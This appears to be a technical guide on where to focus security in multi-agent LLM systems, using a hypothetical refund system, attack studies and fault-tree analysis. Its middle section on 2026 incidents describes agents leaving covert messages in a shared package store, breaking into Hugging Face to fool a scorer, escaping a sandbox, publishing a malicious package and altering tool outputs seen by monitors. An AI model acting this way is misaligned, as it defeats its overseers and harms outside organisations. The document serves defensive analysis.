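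The critical fraction is a share of agents, so it doesn't account for how hard each one is to compromise. On the very uneven network, an attacker who picks agents at random must compromise about six times as many as one who targets the hubs. If each hub is more than about six times as hard to compromise as an ordinary agent, targeting the hubs no longer saves effort. An operator can therefore protect a network by making its hubs harder to reach, even though they remain just as influential.

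Connecting every agent to every other is not a reliable alternative, because the effect depends on the model. Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents at random and found that Phi-4 agents defending their preferred word gave way once committed agents made up 12.8% of a sparse, even network or 28.8% of a fully connected one. The order was reversed for Llama 3.1 70B, at 30.7% on the sparse network and 23.7% on the fully connected one. Extra connections also have mixed effects on the risk of a single channel, which can be lower when the agents at both ends are well connected.

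### Orchestrators and workers

An orchestrator usually sits at a hub of the network and also directs the other agents. Few researchers have compared the same fault in an orchestrator and in a worker, which is needed to find out how much this role adds to the effect of network position.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early study using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, tested six multi-agent systems by making one agent at a time produce subtle errors. Average performance fell by 23.7% in chains, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchies. The researchers attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer and can reject the bad one. In the main experiment, the faulty agents were the ones doing the work, such as the coder or one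 of two debaters, so the result is not a reason to worry less about systems with an orchestrator.

They then put the fault in agents that assign tasks to others. In CAMEL, a system in which one agent instructs another, the score on programming problems was 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Both results suggest that a fault does more harm in the agent that assigns the work, but the gaps are only seven or eight problems out of 164 and could be chance.

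The experiment by Huang and colleagues mostly agrees with the one that found stars dangerous, though its main results may seem to contradict that finding. In both, a bad worker in a centralised team did less damage than a bad agent in a fully connected one. The star was the worst arrangement only when the attacker controlled the central agent. Centralising a system therefore moves risk from the workers to the orchestrator, which helps the operator only if the orchestrator is well protected.

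Even the advantage against bad workers depends on having several workers report on the same matter. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between sound agents in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies. Nearly all of the difference came from faults in the last handover, in which an agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks or decides. In flat teams, the evidence could arrive by another route. For faults earlier in the work, the topologies differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

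The refund system is more like these fragile hierarchies than the resilient ones Huang and colleagues describe, because its supervisor has no second report of the delivery date to check against the first. An orchestrator does little to protect such a system from a bad worker.

More recently, *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) tested a team in which three analysers report to a synthesiser that writes the final answer. All four agents used the same small model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers replaced the synthesiser's model with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the share that got a harmful answer rose from 19.5% to 52.8%. The main results include no test with an altered analyser, so they cannot show how much of this rise comes from the synthesiser's position.

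However, the agent that produces the final answer isn't always the only critical one. In a chain of four agents, altering the first raised the share of harmful answers from 17.6% to 42.8%, even though the three agents after it were unaltered. On two other sets of requests, altering the synthesiser changed little or nothing, because the unaltered team already gave harmful answers to almost nine requests in ten. A test can show which agent matters most only if the system usually behaves well when no agent has been altered.

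In trading, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) reports that an attacker who compromised the risk manager, the agent that makes the final decision, did better with a single prompt than one who controlled nearly all of the incoming data. The researchers do not attribute this result to the risk manager's role, because the attack on it also used more direct access and a more forceful message than the attacks on other agents. Across the whole pipeline, attack success did not rise steadily as the target came closer to the final decision.

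They also found that changes in trading decisions did not correspond to financial harm. An operator who ranks agents by attack success rate alone could therefore devote too much effort to an agent whose errors are frequent but do little harm. *HARP* (2026) records separately whether an attack got past the defences, how much harm it did and how far the harm spread. Its main measure divides the harm across all agents by the harm at the part under attack. The database agent in the headphones case would score high on this measure, because one wrong date led to a wrong decision and a wrong payment.

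Some systems have no orchestrator. Each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to an agent of its choice. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026), a single malicious agent in such a system caused up to 100% of tasks to fail, depending on the attack. The agent holding the task can change it for every later agent, so each agent temporarily has an orchestrator's influence. This leaves no obvious place to concentrate protection.

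### Model strength

The choice of language model can matter as much as an agent's place in the network. In one setting of the star and full-network experiment, the attacker's success, averaged over the arrangements, was 0.49 when the agents used Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, and 0.09 when they used GPT-OSS-120B. That gap is about as large as the one between the hub and a leaf. However, every agent in those runs used a model of similar strength, while many real systems use an expensive model as orchestrator and cheaper ones as workers.

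Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested such mixtures in two widely used coding tools. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 delegated to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and in OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6-sol delegated to the cheaper GPT-5.6-terra. The agents answered 180 questions about fictional events from a store of files, to which the researchers had added forged records without removing the genuine ones. Most forgeries had two signs a careful reader could notice: they were older than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

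The strong model searched the files itself in one arm of the experiment and had to rely on a report from a weaker worker agent in the other. The researchers counted an error when the system answered correctly without the forgery but gave the forger's answer with it. The table shows the number of errors out of 180, with a dash where they ran no test.

| Tool | Forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model relying on weak | Strong model relying on an equal |
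|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Note from a senior archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Notice of a correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | Correction without the two signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex | Note from a senior archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | Several forgeries together | 99 | – | 122 | – |
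| Codex | Notice of a correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Correction without the two signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Same false claim in several files | 0 | – | 0 | – |

In three of these cases, the errors came almost entirely from delegation. The archivist's note produced 20 errors in Claude Code and 44 in Codex, and the combined forgeries produced 75 in Claude Code. The strong models reading alone had made at most one error each. In a simple tool that the researchers wrote, repeating a false claim in several files never fooled the strong models in 540 trials when they read alone, but it produced 553 errors in 900 trials when they relied on weaker workers.

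Delegation alone did not cause the errors. Worker agents as strong as the orchestrator produced hardly any, and weak workers produced none when the files they searched contained no forgeries. In the researchers' own tool, Claude Opus 4.6 made 148 errors when it relied on the small model gpt-oss-20b, 98 with gpt-4o-mini and 4 with a second copy of itself, out of 180 in each case.

In several cases, delegation made no difference. Without the two signs, the forgeries fooled the strong models nearly every time with or without a worker, so delegation could do little to raise the success rate. Repetition had no effect in Codex. Open instructions to the reader, the usual form of prompt injection, failed in every setting tested. The attack also failed in a code repository, where an agent could check the claim with one quick search.

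The paper's title therefore claims too much. Wang and Mannby report only two errors in 1,080 trials for strong models reading alone, but this total leaves out the forgeries that those models often accepted, such as the correction notice that fooled GPT-5.6-sol in 172 of 180 trials. The mixed system also wasn't always as bad as its weakest member. With the combined forgeries in Claude Code, it made 75 errors, while the weak model alone made 136. The weak agent was also the only one that saw the files, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the same harm from a weak agent that only formats the final reply.

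The strong model's problem was probably that it no longer saw the evidence directly. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it noticed the missing catalogue line in all 180 trials. The weaker worker mentioned the problem in only 96 of its 180 reports. The orchestrator then gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 cases where the report omitted the problem, and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it. With the archivist's note, however, the error rate was not significantly lower when the report mentioned the problem, so missing warnings explain only part of the effect.

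In a further test, which used prompts instead of real files, a worker reported to a final agent that never saw the original record. Across the five strong models tested as the final agent, it repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 cases where the worker was wrong. When the researchers gave the final agent the original record, it made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were wrong as often as before.

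Simple precautions also helped in a real coding tool, though with only 40 trials of each. Relying on the worker as usual produced 15 errors. A verifier told only that the files might be unreliable cut this to 1, and one that made the worker quote the original record cut it to 3. Telling the orchestrator to read the original record directly produced no errors.

Which agents are weak also depends on what they read. Across 18 models, Wang and Mannby found that those most resistant to another agent's unsupported claim tended to be the most easily misled by a forged document. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned its correct answer every time it read a forged document, but never when another agent contradicted it without evidence. Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model, abandoned its answer 5% of the time after a forged document and 13% after a contradiction. Operators should therefore test each agent on the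 kind of text it will receive, since they may misidentify the weak agents if they judge by price or general ability.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers forced the orchestrator to delegate by removing its file tools in Claude Code and instructing it to delegate in Codex. In ordinary use, the orchestrator could open the file itself, so errors might be rarer. The questions had two possible answers and concerned made-up facts, and repeated runs on the same fact gave different results 13% of the time. The result is still strong enough to act on when a cheap model is the only model that reads files outsiders can change.

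### Choosing between the two rules

The rules conflict less once the operator separates how likely a compromise is from how much harm follows. For attacks, the expected loss through an agent is the chance that an attacker compromises it, times the chance that the rest of the system acts on what the compromised agent does, times the loss when that happens. The hub and leaf experiment measures something close to the second factor. The forged-file tests cover the first two factors together, because the weak agent has to accept the forgery and the orchestrator has to accept the report. None of these experiments measures how often real attackers compromise an orchestrator.

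Attackers often have an easier route through a worker. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes an orchestrator system with a worker that turns questions into database queries. An attacker who used the system directly could not reach private data, because the database worker could not retrieve it for that user. The attacker could instead get in through data that outsiders could write and a worker would later read.

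An uncompromised orchestrator may then advance the attack by trusting the compromised agent's report. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) documents a run in which a coding orchestrator had one agent change a file's permissions and a second verify the change. The first agent did its job correctly. The second obeyed a planted instruction, made another file unsafe and reported that everything was in order. The orchestrator accepted this report without checking the other file. The compromised agent was the one meant to catch mistakes, and that role is one reason monitors are attractive targets.

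Some invented figures for the refund system show how one rule can outweigh the other. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a month. In 20 of them, the database agent reports a false delivery date. The supervisor acts on 18 of those reports, leading to 18 wrong refunds of $100 each, a loss of $1,800. One attempt takes over the supervisor, which approves $5,000 of false refunds before anyone notices. The operator should protect the supervisor first because the loss is larger, even though attacks on it succeed far less often.

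Suppose the payment software limits refunds to $500 a day, and someone reviews the total every evening and stops the supervisor if the total looks wrong. The loss through the supervisor falls to $500, but the loss through the database agent stays at $1,800 because its wrong refunds are spread over the month and never reach the limit. The next improvement should go to the database agent, even though a single compromise of the supervisor would still do more harm.

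Protecting the orchestrator first therefore makes most sense when it can order large or irreversible actions that no separate check limits. It also makes sense when several workers report on the same facts, since one bad worker is then easier to outvote or catch. The case is stronger if the operator worries mainly about errors and the model's own misbehaviour. These can begin in an agent that no outsider can reach, so the orchestrator's low exposure does not protect against them.

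The weakest reader should get security effort first when outsiders can write what it reads, the agents that decide see only its summary, and firm limits already cap what the orchestrator can do. A stronger model helps in that position only if the false text contains something a careful reader could notice. In the headphones case, the order record gives the wrong date and nothing about it looks odd. The forgeries without warning signs fooled Claude Opus 5 in 175 of 180 trials, so a better database agent would probably not have stopped the refund, but checking the date against the courier's records would have.

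The two rules can also conflict. Letting the orchestrator read the original files protects it from a careless worker's summary, but it also exposes the orchestrator, the most influential agent, to whatever outsiders have written in them. Open instructions failed in Wang and Mannby's tests, but that doesn't mean every such attack will fail. For refunds, it is safer to have ordinary code copy the delivery date from the courier's record and pass only that date to the supervisor, because a date leaves no room for instructions.

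## Parts that many agents share: memory, tools, credentials, sandboxes and monitors

Ranking the agents leaves out the parts they share. In the refund system, the decision on every late claim depends on one stored rule. If someone changes "30 days" to "300 days" in the rule store, the policy agent accurately quotes the changed rule, the supervisor applies it, and the transaction agent pays as instructed. The shop loses money on every late claim until someone notices.

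A shared part can do this much harm because one compromise reaches every agent that uses the part and can outlast the task in which it began. Agents also tend to trust shared parts, as they trusted the database reports in the refund experiments.

A rough estimate of the loss multiplies four numbers:

loss = uses per day × days until someone corrects the part × chance that the agents act on it × loss each time

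If customers make 40 late claims a day, each refund costs $100, and the agents follow the false rule every time for 10 days, the loss is $40,000. One false report from the database agent about one order costs $100. A compromised database agent that misreported every order could cause as large a loss as the false rule, but only while it stayed compromised. In many systems, an agent starts each task with a fresh context, so an instruction injected during one task disappears when the task ends, but a false rule in the rule store carries over to later tasks.

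### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, with tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. The agents were not supposed to communicate with each other, but they all installed software from the same internal package store, which did not isolate its users. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began leaving messages.

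Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

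The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and adds the boundary or record that was missing at each point.

| Date | Event | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training begin leaving requests for one another in the package store | Separation between the store's users |
| June 26 | Agents that started with a shared credential gain administrator access to the store | A separate, limited credential for each workload |
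| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to the test but advise that the run need not stop | A firm rule for when to stop a run |
| July 4–6 | The store fails under heavy use, and OpenAI finds the intrusion and rebuilds the store | Awareness of the message board among the leaders of incident response |
| July 7–8 | Testing resumes, and agents reach the internet through the rebuilt store and start a new board | A network boundary that covered the store as well as the sandboxes |
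| July 11–13 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's production servers | Live monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 | – |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the test environment had left the connection open. The earliest case dated from April, and nobody noticed any of them until July.

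These incidents show which parts can fail, but not how often they do. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that rate comes from one company's tests, in which Claude was told to attack and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic gives its public models. It would be a poor estimate of how often a refund system's sandbox fails. OpenAI had also removed safeguards for its tests.

Disclosed cases are also an uneven sample, because companies find incidents when they look for them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected the intrusions on their own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Without such logs, nobody knows how many systems with the same weaknesses had no incidents.

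Much of the account of the Hugging Face break-in also relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could cover, and the summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), states that the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope. An operator can use the incidents to judge how bad the failure of a shared part could be, but needs other evidence to estimate how likely it is.

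### Memory and document stores

When one agent writes to a shared store and another reads the entry later, the second agent may not learn where the information came from. In the refund system, a customer might claim that a manager exempted her from the 30-day limit. If the customer-facing agent records this in the case notes as "exempt from 30-day limit", the supervisor sees a colleague's note with no sign that the claim came from the customer. A store that serves several customers can also leak one customer's data to another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues prepared for the Australian government, covers cases where an agent handles one party's data that later appears in another party's context.

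The package store at OpenAI accidentally became a shared memory of this kind, and it shows how far influence can spread through one. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. But many agents on the board had impossible tasks and shared the same goal, so these figures probably overstate how readily an ordinary agent would follow a note from an agent it didn't know.

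Resetting an agent's container returned the agent to an earlier state but left the messages it had posted on the board. Restarting a compromised agent would therefore not have removed what it had already told the others.

A shared store can also sustain an attack that would otherwise die out. Suppose a system has readers, which only read and write notes, and actors, which can use tools. Each compromised reader compromises an average of 0.5 other readers, so among readers alone, 100 compromised agents lead to 50 more, then 25, and the attack fades. The same holds among actors. If a shared store also lets each compromised agent compromise an average of 0.6 agents in the other group, each one leads to an average of 1.1 new compromises. Then 100 compromised agents lead to 110 more, then 121, and the attack grows until few uncompromised agents are left. If separate stores reduce the average between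 groups from 0.6 to 0.1, the total average falls from 1.1 to 0.6 and the attack fades again.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar case with unequal groups. The growth factor starts at 1.092 and falls to 0.381 once the operator isolates the agents from outside and limits what persists. The example shows that two harmless-looking groups can be dangerous together, but Matsuoka chose the inputs for illustration, so it doesn't show whether any real system is above or below 1.

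Recovery is hard because other agents may have copied the false entry into summaries, plans or later decisions, and deleting the original leaves those copies in place. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of agent security research, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that damage is much harder to undo when agents share memory than in a single-agent system. To undo the false exemption, the operator of the refund system would need to know which agent wrote it, which entries drew on it and which decisions followed. Nobody can reliably reconstruct this history afterwards unless the store records it as it happens.

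### Tool and rule repositories

Agents fetch tools, software packages and standing rules from repositories, and they usually trust anything with a familiar name. One bad entry goes to every agent that fetches it.

One of Anthropic's incidents shows how fast this can happen. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, because it had concluded that the registry was part of the exercise. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems in that time. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. Claude obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get further into its systems, although it had never heard of the company when it published the package.

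At OpenAI, agents placed their own software in the internal package repository under the name of a trusted package. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. The weakness was much the same as in the PyPI case, but the harm differed because of who happened to fetch the package before someone removed it. When grading a repository, the operator should therefore count the agents that fetch from it and check whether they fetch automatically.

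PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, but removal only stops new downloads. It did not cancel the stolen credentials or shut Claude out of the systems it had already entered. An operator needs a record of who installed each package version and which decisions relied on each stored rule. The shop with the 300-day rule could restore the correct rule in a minute, but finding the 400 wrong refunds would take much longer, and the shop might recover little of the money.

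### Credentials

When many agents share a credential, each gets all of its permissions, and their actions are hard to tell apart in a log. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package store. In May, agents built their first message board using only that credential, without exploiting any flaw.

Credentials also spread by copying. On July 10, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could pick them up. An inventory of only the credentials an operator has issued would have missed these.

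An agent can also misuse a credential it doesn't hold by getting the holder to act for it, as in the headphones case. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. More agents can therefore misuse a credential than hold it.

Cancelling a credential is easy in principle, but it cuts off every workload that relies on it, and an intruder may already have made replacements. On July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The day before, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access using key material from earlier activity, which they found in a part of the package store that anyone could read. OpenAI eventually removed the store from that research environment.

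*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. This kind of recovery requires clean copies to rebuild from. Matsuoka warns that if the same credentials give access to the backups, an attacker can damage those too, or the operator may restore a copy that already contains the attack.

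### The sandbox and its network boundary

A sandbox contains an agent only if its boundary also covers everything the agent can reach indirectly. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the package store they depended on could fetch things from outside. An inventory that listed the store only as a source of software would not have shown that it was also a way out of the sandbox.

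Anthropic's boundary failed for a simpler reason, which was that it was open and nobody had checked. The instructions said there was no internet access, so Claude took real companies for part of the exercise. In four runs against one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it had evidence that its target was real.

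Anthropic cautions against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but they still give operators good reason not to rely on the agent to notice that the sandbox is open. According to Anthropic, measures that could have caught the problem earlier include carefully checking every internet path before a test begins and monitoring the logs live. Checking the paths takes little effort, because a short program inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside address and stop the run if it succeeds.

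The sandbox boundary is the easiest shared part to repair. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. But rebuilding a sandbox does not fix what has already happened outside it, and a week later Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation.

### The underlying model

Agents that all run on one model share its habits as well as its errors, and those habits can remain after everything else is fixed. The model behind most of the Hugging Face activity had been in training while agents were using the earlier message board. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. After OpenAI rebuilt the package store and restarted testing, agents had a new board running within about a day.

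OpenAI thinks that training probably made the agents more likely to think of using the store as a message board. That is plausible but unproven, since nobody compared them with a model that had trained without a board. The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

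The agents' instructions and surrounding software can greatly change their behaviour even when the model stays the same. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production set-up cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was testing its own set-up on a known problem, and other set-ups may reduce the tendency less. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that tests of a single agent cannot show how a large group of agents will develop.

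The model is the hardest shared part to recover. OpenAI reported that the workloads on this family of models were shut down by July 23. It stopped training and running the model and those derived from it on July 25, then found another version still in use on July 29. A shop that rents its model from a supplier can't do any of this. It can switch to another model, but must then retest all five agents.

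### The monitor

A monitor reads what many agents write, so a fault in it can weaken the protection of all of them. The monitor can fail because it misses a problem, detects a problem but can't stop it, or leads other parts of the system to check less carefully because they rely on it.

OpenAI's security tools detected unusual network activity, but the company was monitoring agents' reasoning mainly in internal coding work, and not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, and it does not include how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised in the preceding weeks.

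Human monitors also depend on what they can see. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an approval screen that shows "Update customer record" when the action would change a production database directly. When several agents contribute to an action, there may be no single screen that shows the whole sequence. The paper's list of threats came from an AI-assisted exercise with expert review, so it can be used as a list of things to check, but it doesn't show how common they are.

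A monitor can also read a false record. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In these cases, the transcript showed one command while the agent had run another. All the alterations they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones. The AI models they used to search the transcripts missed some alterations that they later found by other means.

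OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues assumed that a grader would read transcripts like theirs. The disagreement matters to any operator whose monitor relies on a tool's own report of its actions. In the refund system, a monitor should compare the transaction agent's log with the payment provider's records, which the agent cannot edit.

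An accurate alert achieves little if nobody acts on it. On June 27, OpenAI's staff correctly traced an alert to agents that were using the package store as a message board and a route through the network, but the run continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts, and staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer need a confident diagnosis to stop a dangerous run, though they will sometimes stop harmless work.

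The operator also has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. If the refund system stops making payments, customers wait for their money, and an attacker can block refunds by crashing the monitor. If it keeps making payments, an attacker can crash the monitor to get payments through unchecked. Stopping is the safer choice for large payments, and the operator could let small ones continue up to a fixed daily total.

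The least obvious failure occurs when the monitor works well enough for other agents to defer to it. In *The Capability Paradox*, Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which worker agents report to a manager. The attackers hid harmful requests in stories that suited the workers' field, without the usual wording of a prompt injection, and the workers passed the requests to the manager in their reports. Across 42,000 attacks, with 12 manager models and 7 arrangements of workers, the average attack success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9% as the workers became more capable, with a peak of 94.4%.

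This appears to contradict the forged-file experiments by Wang and Mannby, in which stronger workers made the system safer. The difference may be that a harmful request inside a plausible story, unlike most of those forgeries, has no warning signs. A more capable worker may then write a more convincing report, which the manager has less reason to doubt. If so, a weak monitor is still no safer in general, since it would miss the forgeries, but even a strong monitor needs other checks behind it.

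An operator can measure this effect by running the same attacks with and without the monitor and counting wrong refunds rather than alerts. If the supervisor approves more bad claims when the monitor has passed them, it is treating the lack of an alert as evidence that the claims are valid. In that case, the operator should hide the monitor's verdict from the supervisor and run the code that checks the delivery date regardless of that verdict.

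## Calculating each part's importance with fault trees

There are strong reasons to protect the supervisor, the shared rule store and the agent that reads outsiders' text. The evidence for each comes from different experiments and incidents, so their importance is hard to compare. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with thousands of pumps and valves. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause an accident, and assign a probability to each failure. They then calculate importance measures, which quantify how much the total risk depends on each part.

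According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986 because an early calculation had given a mission a low chance of success. The nuclear industry adopted the method earlier, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

### Fault trees and cut sets

The analyst starts from the outcome to avoid, called the top event, and works down through its causes. Gates connect the causes to their effects. An OR gate means any one cause is enough to produce the effect, while an AND gate means all the causes must occur together.

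In the refund system, the top event is paying a claim that the system should refuse. No agent could previously check the delivery date that the database agent reports, but suppose the operator now has the policy agent compare that date with the courier's tracking data. A wrong refund can then happen if the transaction agent pays without a proper instruction, if the supervisor approves the claim against the evidence, or if the database agent reports a false date and the policy agent misses it. An OR gate joins these three routes, and an AND gate joins the two failures in the third.

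A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. The refund tree has three minimal cut sets: the transaction agent alone, the supervisor alone, and the database and policy agents together. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains. The transaction agent and the supervisor are therefore single points of failure, but the database agent no longer is because of the new check.

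Now take some invented figures. On each invalid claim, the transaction agent fails with probability 0.001 and the supervisor with probability 0.002. The database agent gives a false date with probability 0.05, and the policy agent misses a false date with probability 0.1. The total risk is about

0.001 + 0.002 + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.008

or eight wrong refunds for every 1,000 invalid claims. Adding the routes counts a claim twice if two of them occur together, but the exact answer, 0.00798, is almost the same. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.1 assumes that the two failures are unrelated, which may be untrue of agents that share a model.

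### Three measures of importance

Each measure compares the present risk with the risk after a change to one part. The analyst assumes either that the part has certainly failed or that it never fails, then recalculates the total risk.

- Birnbaum importance is the risk with the part failed minus the risk with it sound.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that comes from cut sets containing the part.
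- Risk achievement worth is the risk with the part failed divided by the present risk. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, set out measures of this kind for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

If the database agent has failed, the risk is 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.1 = 0.103, because only the policy agent's check can then stop a false date from leading to a payment. If the database agent is sound, the risk is 0.003. Its Birnbaum importance is the difference, 0.1. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.005 / 0.008 = 0.625, and its risk achievement worth is 0.103 / 0.008, or about 13.

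| Part | Chance of failure | Risk if failed | Risk if sound | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction agent | 0.001 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.125 | 125 |
| Supervisor | 0.002 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 125 |
| Database agent | 0.05 | 0.103 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.625 | 13 |
| Policy agent | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 7 |

The database and policy agents rank first by Fussell-Vesely importance and last by risk achievement worth. The order reverses because Fussell-Vesely importance measures how much each part contributes to the current risk, while risk achievement worth measures how much the risk would rise if the part always failed. The supervisor contributes only a quarter of the wrong refunds because it rarely fails, but if it failed every time, the system would pay every invalid claim.

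The reversal occurs partly because Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on how often the part itself fails. Fussell-Vesely importance is Birnbaum importance multiplied by the part's chance of failure and divided by the total risk. The database agent has about a tenth of the supervisor's Birnbaum importance but fails 25 times as often, so it accounts for more of the present risk.

*Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) points out that the right measure depends on the decision. Fussell-Vesely importance suits an operator who wants fewer wrong refunds next month, because it shows the most risk that improving a part could remove. A perfect database agent would remove 62.5% of the risk, and a perfect supervisor only 25%. Risk achievement worth suits an operator deciding which parts to guard against sudden deterioration, such as from a careless model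 update or a takeover by an attacker. By that measure, the supervisor and the transaction agent rank highest, even if neither has ever made a mistake.

The operator shouldn't divide a budget in proportion to the Fussell-Vesely figures. They add up to more than 1, because the database and policy agents share a cut set and perfecting either would remove the same risk. They also leave out what an improvement costs. Halving the database agent's errors would cut the risk by 0.0025, and halving the supervisor's would cut it by 0.001. If the work on the database agent cost three times as much, improving the supervisor would reduce the risk slightly more per dollar. Similarly, NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* notes that when nuclear plants sort equipment by importance and set requirements for each group, nobody quantifies how those requirements affect the risk.

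A fault tree also covers only its own top event. The database agent could leak every customer's records without causing a wrong refund, so leaks need a separate tree. A part that is unimportant in one tree can be vital in another, and adding the results together could obscure a serious risk if a less harmful one is more common.

### How US nuclear plants sort their equipment

US regulations long divided nuclear plant equipment into "safety-related" and everything else, based on a fixed list of accidents that a plant had to withstand. Later risk analyses showed that some safety-related equipment mattered little, while some other equipment mattered a lot. Since 2004, plants have been able to choose a rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that also sorts equipment by its calculated importance (eCFR, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*). The rule creates four risk-informed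 safety classes, or RISC categories.

| Category | Older label | Importance to safety | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Safety-related | Significant | Existing special requirements stay; the plant monitors performance and reports failures of significant functions |
| RISC-2 | Not safety-related | Significant | The plant monitors performance, checks that upkeep supports the reliability assumed in the analysis, and reports failures of significant functions |
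| RISC-3 | Safety-related | Low | Many special requirements fall away, including those for quality assurance; the plant still inspects, tests and repairs |
| RISC-4 | Not safety-related | Low | The same special requirements fall away where they applied |

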